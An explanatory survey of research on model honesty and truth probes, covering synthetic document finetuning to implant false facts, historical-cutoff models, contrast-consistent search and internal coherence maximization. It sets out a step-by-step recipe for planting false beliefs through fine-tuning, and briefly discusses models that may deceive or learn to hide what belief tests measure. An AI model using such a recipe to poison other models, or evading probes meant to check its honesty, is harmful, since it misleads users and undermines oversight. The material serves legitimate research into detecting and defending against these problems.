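An examiner with a correct answer key can show that a model is wrong about particular questions and estimate how often it will be wrong about similar ones. The estimate doesn't extend to very different questions. Lin and colleagues warn that a model that scores well on TruthfulQA may still be untruthful in a specialised field.

An answer key is limited to what its writers know. A test written in 1543, for example, would have counted it as wrong to say that the Earth moves. A test made of settled questions also can't detect the evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe. Anthropic argues that work on honesty matters most where people can't check the answer, such as when they look for flaws in complex outputs.

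For some questions, such as which new drugs will work, an examiner can record the model's answer now and mark it when the clinical trial results come out.

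## Experiments that change what the model is trained on

An answer key can show that a model is wrong, but not how much of the error comes from its training text. Researchers can study that by changing the text and keeping the training method the same. Some have trained models on documents about invented facts, and others have trained them only on text that is at least about a century old.

### How to implant a false fact

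Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a method called synthetic document finetuning to make a model treat false claims as true. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method works as follows:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, including supporting evidence and consequences.
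2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then propose specific documents, write them and revise them.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of each document. Without the tag, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Run next-token training on the mixture, starting from a finished chat model.

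The invented documents average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. They resemble the forged file on Bishop Stubbs, except that one model writes them and another is trained on them.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They also tried two methods that take less compute: a system prompt that asserted the claim as convincingly as possible, and AlphaEdit, which directly changes the parameters that link a subject to a fact.

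### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

A model that repeats "450°F" might only be parroting its new documents, so Slocum and colleagues looked for three signs of a deeper belief.

The researchers also checked whether the claim spread to related questions. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the true one, and they left out ambiguous responses. Synthetic documents and prompting usually passed this test, while AlphaEdit mostly failed.

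They then challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions. Models that had only been prompted often gave up the claim. Models trained on the documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model with details from the invented world.

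Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tried four ways of making it think for longer. None consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was the commonly advised oven temperature but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F.

Finally, they tested the model with truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish a model's internal states for true statements from its internal states for false ones. A standard probe usually classed the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. It did the same for many prompted models, even though those models dropped the claim under pressure, so passing this test is weaker evidence of belief than sticking to the claim in an argument.

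A stricter probe mistook fewer implanted falsehoods for truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained the probe on examples that included implanted claims, testing it each time on a claim it hadn't seen. It detected all but the most plausible falsehoods. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe detected, because the invented documents contain unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have responded to traces of that style.

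Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, read internal states differently, by translating the states in a model's middle layers into words and measuring how strongly terms such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. When given a false fact, a model that hadn't been trained on it produced many such terms. A model trained on documents about that fact produced few, although it still produced them for false facts it hadn't been trained on.

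They also warn that rewarding a model for something similar to what these tests measure can spoil the measurements. They rewarded one model for acting on a fact in its prompt without mentioning the prompt, which is close to how they scored belief. The reward raised the model's scores, but it may have taught the model only to stop mentioning the prompt.

Together, the tests show that training on false text can give a model a false belief, in the sense of a stable pattern of behaviour. By that standard, the cake model is honest when it recommends 450°F, and questioning it about its own views would not reveal the error.

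### Does the rest of the model's knowledge protect it?

The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the stricter probe catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the text ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
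| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its answer depended on the task, so it had no settled belief about gravity.

The probability the model assigned to a claim before training predicted how well training instilled it. Slocum and colleagues measured this by giving the model multiple-choice questions before training and recording the probability it assigned to the false option. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation across the 24 claims on most of their measures. The model's own 1-to-10 rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

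What a model has already learned does seem to protect it somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show whether consistency provides that protection. The inverse cube law conflicts with orbits, tides and much else in physics, but it also conflicts with the correct law, which many textbooks state directly. The model might resist the false law simply because the correct one was repeated so often. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need falsehoods that the original text contradicts equally often but that conflict with different numbers of other facts.

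The protection also weakens when the model is trained on a larger number of different false documents. For one of the blatant falsehoods, the model gave the false answer about 80% of the time on open-ended questions after training on 40,000 different documents, and 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 repeated documents.

The protection also doesn't favour truth as such. Models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. When they did, they usually moved to the true claim if the falsehood was blatant and to the false one if it was more plausible. In both cases they moved towards the claim they found easier to believe. In a model with the medical knowledge of 1979, the same tendency would have worked against a true report that bacteria cause ulcers.

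Careful human readers also guard against falsehoods by considering the source. Slocum and colleagues found little sign that the models did this. They rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the results barely changed. They also put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the other falsehoods, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

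One instruction did prevent the false belief. When the researchers trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend the claim was true, the model went back to the correct answer once they removed the prompt. They think the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

These results bear on the Scientist AI proposal, which would keep "someone wrote X" apart from "X is true". Ordinary next-token training apparently doesn't keep them apart, even when a label on the document makes the difference explicit. But the evidence comes from short, intense fine-tuning in which every document on the topic agreed. The original training text usually includes corrections of a false claim as well, so a model may handle sources better when it learns from that text.

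### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an online post about two small Llama models, tested whether models trained on a false claim adjust their probabilities for related statements to match. For example, if a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024, schools would probably have updated their science lessons in 2025. A consistent model that accepts the discovery should raise its probability for the new lessons and lower it for their absence. For each of three implanted claims, the post used a truth probe to read the model's probability for 20 related statements and their negations. The table shows the averages for the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, before and after training.

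| Implanted claim | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake batter needs frozen butter, and similar bad advice | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| A dwarf planet was discovered in 2024 | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

Only the claim about sums spread to related statements as it should have. For the other two claims, the claim itself became more likely, but related statements became slightly less likely. In the smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, related statements became more likely in all three cases, but training also changed the readings for unrelated statements, which should have stayed the same.

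The figures also allow a simple check of coherence, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. In the larger model, the averages added up to 0.87, 0.97 and 0.98 before training and to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.88 afterwards, further from 1 each time. In the smaller model, the sums moved closer to 1 in two cases and further away in the third. A probe's reading only roughly approximates a probability, but there is no sign here that a model reliably adjusts its other beliefs to fit something new it has learned.

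The post also reports that training on false facts reduced the separation between ordinary true and false statements, such as those about whether the Great Wall is in China. In the larger model, the gap between the average readings for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to an average of 0.73. The post attributes this drop to the falsehoods, but one of its control experiments makes this doubtful. Training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so much of the drop may come from the change of subject.

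Sutradhar and Roger used a different test and found a related problem. They asked models whether things were real or fictional, using 24 real things and 24 that were either famous fictions, such as Hogwarts, or newly invented. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

### A model that stopped reading in 1930

Researchers can also study how a model depends on its training text by leaving out everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published before it are out of copyright in the United States.

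For comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a twin model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages. The twin did better on standard tests of knowledge, as expected, since many of the questions concern things that didn't exist in 1930. When they removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half. The models were already similar on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

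The researchers suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from subject matter and poor scans. In a separate experiment, text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient for training as the same text typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. A wrong answer from talkie can come from a scanning error or from a belief of the 1920s.

Some questions, such as "How many chromosomes does a human cell have?", made sense in 1930 but have a different accepted answer today. A filter that removes only questions about subjects unfamiliar in 1930 would keep this one, and a model that accurately reproduced textbooks from that time would be marked wrong.

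Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later history was to talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated

surprise = −log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes,

where a byte is roughly one letter. A description of 100 bytes to which the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2. The average rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

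All of these events happened, so surprise is a poor sign of falsehood. Surprise depends on names, vocabulary and style as well as on what took place. Talkie's surprise could easily be lower for a false report about a 1920s politician than for a true report about a spacecraft.

### Later facts that slipped in

A model trained on old text is useful for such experiments only if the text really is old. Levine and colleagues built a filter to detect anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer text can enter the training data when old books carry modern introductions or footnotes, or when library records give the wrong date.

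Post-training gave the chat version of talkie another source of modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had a current Claude model judge talkie's replies.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they allowed only replies made of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

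They then asked several historical models about 1,744 events from the past three centuries. A strict pass required the correct year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. A relaxed pass required only the detail.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
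| TypewriterLM, best version on the strict test | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

"Earlier" and "later" mean before and after each model's own cutoff. The leakage rates are low, but they are hard to interpret for TypewriterLM. It also failed to recall most events from its own period, so it could have seen later facts without being able to produce them.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, which concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In both cases the library had dated a series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter.

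### Scoring a model for fitting its period

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that deliberately rewards agreement with old text. It has 866 questions based on 187 English-language sources from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897 or a history by an Indian nationalist in 1922, and the correct answer is nearly always what the source contains. Sixty-two of the questions check whether a model declines to answer when people of the time couldn't have known the answer.

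One scoring method uses the probabilities a model gives to the authentic answer and to several wrong or anachronistic ones. By this method, talkie's base version came first, with a Brier score of 0.157 against 0.163 for its modern twin. It gave the authentic answer the highest probability on 44% of the knowledge and reasoning questions, compared with 34% for the twin.

The ranking changed when models had to write their own answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on the knowledge and reasoning questions, and the chat version of talkie scored 23%. So a model trained on modern text can be better at describing what people believed in 1900 than a model trained on nothing later than 1930. Every model except the chat version of talkie scored lower on writing passages to fit a given context, where the best score was about 72, compared with an average of 90 for genuine passages.

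Such an answer from GPT-6 Astra resembles an explanation of a tarot card, since both the model and the user treat it as a description of someone else's view. Talkie has no later view to compare it with. The test was not designed to distinguish these two cases and cannot do so.

### What a calibrated model from 1930 should say

The following is an argument about what a model like talkie ought to do, not a finding about what it does.

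In 1923 the biologist Theophilus Painter published a count of 48 human chromosomes, and textbooks adopted it. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan reported the correct number, 46, in 1956. A sentence about the number of human chromosomes in a 1930 textbook would nearly always end in "48", so a model that matched this text might give "48" a probability of 97%.

Because its training text covers many decades, the same model could check whether textbooks from 1930 still agreed with what textbooks from 1880 presented as settled. If 160 out of 200 numerical claims survived, the survival rate would be 80%, well below the confidence with which the older authors wrote.

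It could then identify which claims are most like the one about chromosomes. Perhaps 100 of the 200 had support from several independent methods, and 95 of those survived. The other 100 rested on a single method, and 65 of those survived. The second group is the better comparison, because counting chromosomes in 1930 depended on one difficult technique and investigators had disagreed about the result. Hans von Winiwarter, for example, had counted 47 in men in 1912.

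Surviving for fifty years isn't the same as being true, so the model needs one more step:

P(true) = P(survives) × P(true | survives) + P(overturned) × P(true | overturned).

If 95% of surviving claims are true, and 5% of overturned ones were true after all, the probability that the figure is right is 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.05, or about 64%. The model should answer that current textbooks give 48, that researchers have often revised counts of this kind, and that the figure has roughly a two in three chance of being right.

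If about 64 of every 100 such claims are true, adjusting the probability the model gives each one from 97% to 64% improves its Brier score from 0.34 to 0.23.

The improvement comes entirely from the old text, even though the answer no longer agrees with that text's claims about chromosomes. It relies instead on the text's record of how often people investigated a claim and found it to be wrong. A collection of only 1930 textbooks would contain much less of that information, however consistent the books were with one another.

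Several of the numbers are uncertain even in principle. The model can't learn from its own text how many surviving claims are true, because some errors from 1880 were still undetected in 1930. It also has to assume that science will keep correcting its errors at the past rate. If single-method claims kept failing at the same rate for another fifty years, only 42% would last the full century, though claims that have survived one round of testing are probably less likely to fail than new ones.

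It isn't clear that training would lead a model to reason this way unprompted. The models that Slocum and colleagues trained were barely affected by who had written a document, or even by a warning that it was false, which suggests that next-token training alone may not teach a model to discount its sources. Researchers could test this by asking a historical model for its confidence in a few hundred scientific claims from 1930 and scoring its answers against present-day knowledge. They would first have to check the training data for later text, since even one modern footnote about chromosomes could make the model appear to have predicted later findings.

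From a well-calibrated answer, a reader in 1930 could have learned not to depend on 48 as the number of human chromosomes, but not that the number was 46. Finding that out took better methods of preparing cells and another count.

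## Methods that look for truth through consistency

Developers may have to train AI systems on questions whose answers no person can check, just as nobody in 1930 could have checked an answer about the number of human chromosomes. Human text and human ratings can mislead a system on such questions. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposes searching a model's internal states for something that is consistent in the way truth must be. For example, a statement and its negation can't both be true. A developer can look for this consistency without knowing any of the answers, and it may be the only signal available when nobody knows them.

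### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues called their method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It trains a truth probe in four steps, without using any known answers:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token.
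3. Subtract the average state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be the last word.
4. Train the probe to convert each state into a number between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true.

Let p⁺ be the probe's reading for the "Yes" text and p⁻ its reading for the "No" text. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

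(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency penalty, on the left, is zero when the two readings add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so the confidence penalty, on the right, pushes the smaller reading towards 0.

| Reading for "Yes" | Reading for "No" | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
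| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that labels "cats are mammals" true and one that labels it false can both have a total penalty of zero. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires some known answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without known answers. Joining a true statement to a false one always gives a false statement, so the group containing these combined statements should be the false one.

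"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, including questions about the tone of film reviews, the topics of news articles and common sense. The averages leave out one model because its training had included most of these sets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each of the two possible answers was given half the time, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS also depended less on the wording of the prompt than the models' own answers did.

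In another test, each prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the models. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 82.1% on that model without the misleading text and 83.8% with it. Apparently the model's internal states still separated right answers from wrong ones when its outputs did so less well. A developer trying to catch a dishonest model would need this to be true, but the evidence here comes from a single model.

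Many of the questions had little to do with facts about the world. For example, anyone can tell whether a film review is positive by reading it. These results show that a probe can find an answer the model has worked out, but not that it can find one that people don't know.

### Banana, shed and Alice

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features in a language model besides truth would be consistent across negations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the same condition. Take, for instance, whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Give the "Yes" text a reading of h and the "No" text a reading of 1 − h. The penalty is then

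(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible.

They also proved a version for probes whose readings aren't exactly 0 or 1. For any trained probe, they replace both readings for some of the questions with 1 minus the reading, so a pair of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, with the same penalty. (For pairs that don't quite add up to 1, the proof uses a corrected penalty that treats 0 and 1 alike.) By choosing which questions to reverse, one could turn the probe into a classifier for anything without raising its penalty.

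The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. For example, a simple probe may be unable to read off the number of letters in a question. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, each trained from different random starting values, instead identified the added word perfectly. Since both texts in a pair contain the same added word, the probes must have responded to a combination, such as "Banana" with "positive" and "Shed" with "negative".

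No real dataset is likely to contain such a pattern, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural one. They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end, without tracking an opinion at all.

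Another experiment makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. The prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic. She was right except when the topic was a company, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The model then received new texts that Alice hadn't commented on. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half predicted the wrong answers she would have given about companies, while the rest predicted the right ones.

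Consistency may also have had little to do with CCS's original success. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data varies most, and it has no rule about negation. When applied to the differences between paired texts, it made predictions much like those of CCS, and in the original tests it was about 97% as accurate as CCS. Both methods seem to get most of their accuracy from the pairing of the texts, and they then find whatever differs most within the pairs.

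Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. They argue that a method that detected knowledge wouldn't depend on details of the prompt like this. The result is weaker evidence than the Alice experiments, because a literal reading can change the question. For example, if someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, "seven years of bad luck" is correct if the question is about folklore but false if it is taken literally.

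According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann also found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth. Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). CCS already subtracts the most prominent difference, the last word, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. Their method first sorts the internal states into clusters, such as the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts, and then subtracts each cluster's own average. This should remove a distraction that splits the data into clear clusters, but the most prominent remaining difference could still be something other than truth.

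Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs can be logically consistent, so a stricter consistency test wouldn't exclude them. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt Burns's earlier suggestion that there would be few enough candidates for a developer to list them and pick out the model's own beliefs.

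### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by requiring more than an absence of contradiction. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels in which each one is predictable from all the others. If "True" and "False" follow a concept that the model knows, such as correct arithmetic, then a model that sees every label but one can usually guess the missing one. If someone assigned the labels at random, it can't. The score for a set of labels is

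α × (sum of log P(label | its statement, all the other labels)) − contradictions,

where P is the probability from a base model and α sets the balance between the two parts. For four statements, the sum is −0.4 if the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, and −2.8 if it gives each one 0.5.

The rules about contradiction are simple. The rule for mathematics is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. Such rules matter because labels would also be very predictable if every one were "True".

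With 2,560 statements, nobody could try every combination of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label eight statements at random.
2. Pick another statement and give it the label that the model finds more probable, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, replace the labels involved with the consistent ones that score best.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
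5. Repeat, sometimes returning to statements that already have a label.

A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted when T is 10 and less than a 1% chance when T is 1. The search can therefore escape a bad start, then settle as T falls. Unlike CCS, the method doesn't need an answer key to tell the two groups apart, because the model has learned what the word "True" means from ordinary text.

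Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the same base model on its own labels and tested it on new statements. They compared the results with those from fine-tuning on other labels and from CCS.

| Task | Labels from people or the answer key | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
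| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

The comparison labels for the helpfulness task came from single human raters, and the test used the majority view of four. ICM did better than the single raters' labels, but "correct" here means what most of the four raters preferred. For the blog posts, the comparison labels came from the answer key. People were right only 60% of the time on this task, so ICM brought out an ability that the model had and human judges mostly lacked.

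Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's human labels, though it scored lower on mathematics and code. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants, so the comparison measures agreement with Anthropic's standards for a good reply.

They also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. Its hidden rule was that poems that mention the sun are better than poems that don't. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. They say the concept must already be "salient" to the model. Coherence can bring out a concept the model has learned, but the search can't identify which concept the developer has in mind.

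### Did coherence find the truth on TruthfulQA?

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for this approach. The questions invite popular misconceptions, so a search that picked the popular answer should have done badly, but this one did almost as well as the answer key.

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) identified a flaw in that result. For this dataset, the consistency rule came from the answer key. Two answers had to receive the same label if the key marked them alike, and opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and its false answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forced the search to label all four true or all four false. If the model had learned that London is a capital, the search could therefore label Saint Petersburg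 false even if the model had learned nothing about that city.

The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule. But a modern base model has been trained on many corrections of these misconceptions, and the true answers differ from the false ones in wording. Truth may therefore be the most prominent pattern in this dataset's labels, which would make it a poor guide to how the method handles misconceptions that nobody has corrected yet.

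Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM matter. They gave a base model a few examples with random labels, which showed the format of the task but not the answers. This recovered 53% to 93% of the improvement from correctly labeled examples. They then tried a simple form of bootstrapping, which used the model's answers from one round as examples for the next and removed contradictions each time. It recovered 83% to 100%. A large part of the apparent learning without labels therefore comes from the model learning what the task is.

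Their results qualify the claim that such methods equal human supervision. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around ten percentage points, while their simple methods improved less and in most cases not at all. They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't have known when to stop.

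Some evidence still suggests that coherence itself contributes. Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until those labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models trained on ICM's labels did better, presumably because ICM's mistakes fit the model's understanding of the task, while random mistakes only add noise. This makes coherent labels good for training, but their errors are harder to notice because they fit the pattern of the other labels.

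### When something else stands out more than truth

Most tests of these methods have used convenient data, in which truth is the most prominent difference between statements, half the statements are true, and each has a definite answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets without these properties and used them to test CCS, PCA, bootstrapping and several other methods on Llama models. They didn't run ICM, which is very slow, but bootstrapping had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's.

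One test was a more realistic version of the Alice experiment. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think this is because a person's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

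Political opinion was a stronger distraction. The test used comments from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods found it, but when it asked whether the comments were factually correct, nearly all of them still produced labels that fitted political leaning better than accuracy. The only exceptions were some combinations of many PCA probes. A political outlook has the structure these methods look for, since its claims rarely contradict one another and knowing a few of them helps to predict the rest.

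The model in this test had only 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. It may not have known whether many of the comments were accurate, which would have left politics as the clearest pattern. Whether or not it knew, the method would give the developer political labels presented as judgments of truth.

The proportion of true statements also mattered. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA got worse when every solution in the training data was correct but, surprisingly, not when every solution was incorrect. Canavan and colleagues also ran a more practical test, in which methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% safe, as is usual when looking for rare sabotage. No method that learned from this data ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time, where chance is 50%.

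The test most relevant to calibration mixed mathematical claims with political claims on which people disagree about values. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematical claims and middling scores to the political ones. Every method without access to the correct labels was about equally confident on both.

CCS's penalty encourages overconfidence. If the evidence for an answer is 60 to 40, readings of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while readings of 1 and 0 incur none. Unlike a proper scoring rule, this penalty favors certainty regardless of the evidence. A reading of 0.9 from such a probe therefore doesn't mean the claim has a 90% chance of being true. The other methods in the test don't share this penalty, so it can't be the only cause of their overconfidence.

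Canavan and colleagues tried combining many probes, and combining CCS with labels from easier questions. Both helped in some tests, but neither was reliable. Their main worry is that failures would go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no answer key to reveal that the labels followed politics or flattery. None of the tests used a false belief that almost everyone shares, which Shrivastava and colleagues name as a likely case of failure. The closest test used political comments, and there the labels followed the political opinion instead of the truth.

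### Probes trained on known answers

Developers can avoid some of these problems by training a probe on statements whose truth they know, then using it on harder ones. Correct labels show which feature the probe should track, at least on the training statements. According to Canavan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found in 2025 that such probes can generalize from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions.

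Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked safe commands above malicious ones 87% of the time, better than any method that had learned from the unbalanced data. This transfer from arithmetic to sabotage suggests that the larger model represents something like truth across very different subjects. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 67%. The same kind of probe also followed political leaning when the prompt asked about accuracy, so training a probe on labeled easy questions doesn't guarantee that it will follow truth on hard ones.

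A probe of this kind usually places statements along a single line, with true at one end and false at the other. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. It did better than existing probes across sixteen models and three datasets. The results indicate that models represent truth and falsehood along separate directions rather than as simple opposites. If so, a low reading for "true" may mean only that the model has no information. For example, the probe should classify a statement about a drug invented in 2020 as "neither" when applied to the old medical model. CCS can't give that result, because its penalty forces it to label one text in every pair true and the other false.

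A probe can also disagree with what the model outputs. Liu and colleagues examined such disagreements in *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) and found only a few that looked like deception, although CCS's success with misleading prompts might suggest that the model knows the truth and is lying. Others were confabulation, in which the model answers without any firm knowledge. In others, the probe was more accurate on some questions and the outputs were more accurate on different ones. They attribute most disagreements to different routes through the model, not to a hidden intention to answer wrongly.

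That finding is from 2023, and newer models may behave differently, as Liu and colleagues expected. But it means that a developer can't treat a disagreement between probe and output as proof of dishonesty, because the model may have no settled belief. Agreement between them doesn't show that the answer is right either, since a standard probe classified the implanted oven temperature of 450°F as true.

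Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a clear way to label what a model knows rather than what people think it knows. A probe trained on human labels could therefore have the same fault as the evaluation simulator.

### Which coherent answers does the search find?

The coherence theory of truth faces the objection that two rival systems of belief can be equally coherent. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, 2026) showed something similar in practice in an experiment on opinions. They told a model whose answers to survey questions to predict, such as those of Republicans, Democrats or people in a particular country, and then ran ICM on the questions. They used the resulting labels as examples in prompts for new questions.

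On a survey of Americans by political affiliation, ICM's labels led to 81.9% accuracy and the real survey answers to 81.0%. On a survey of different countries, the figures were 71.7% and 71.2%. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse on both surveys, so coherence clearly helped in predicting what each group thinks.

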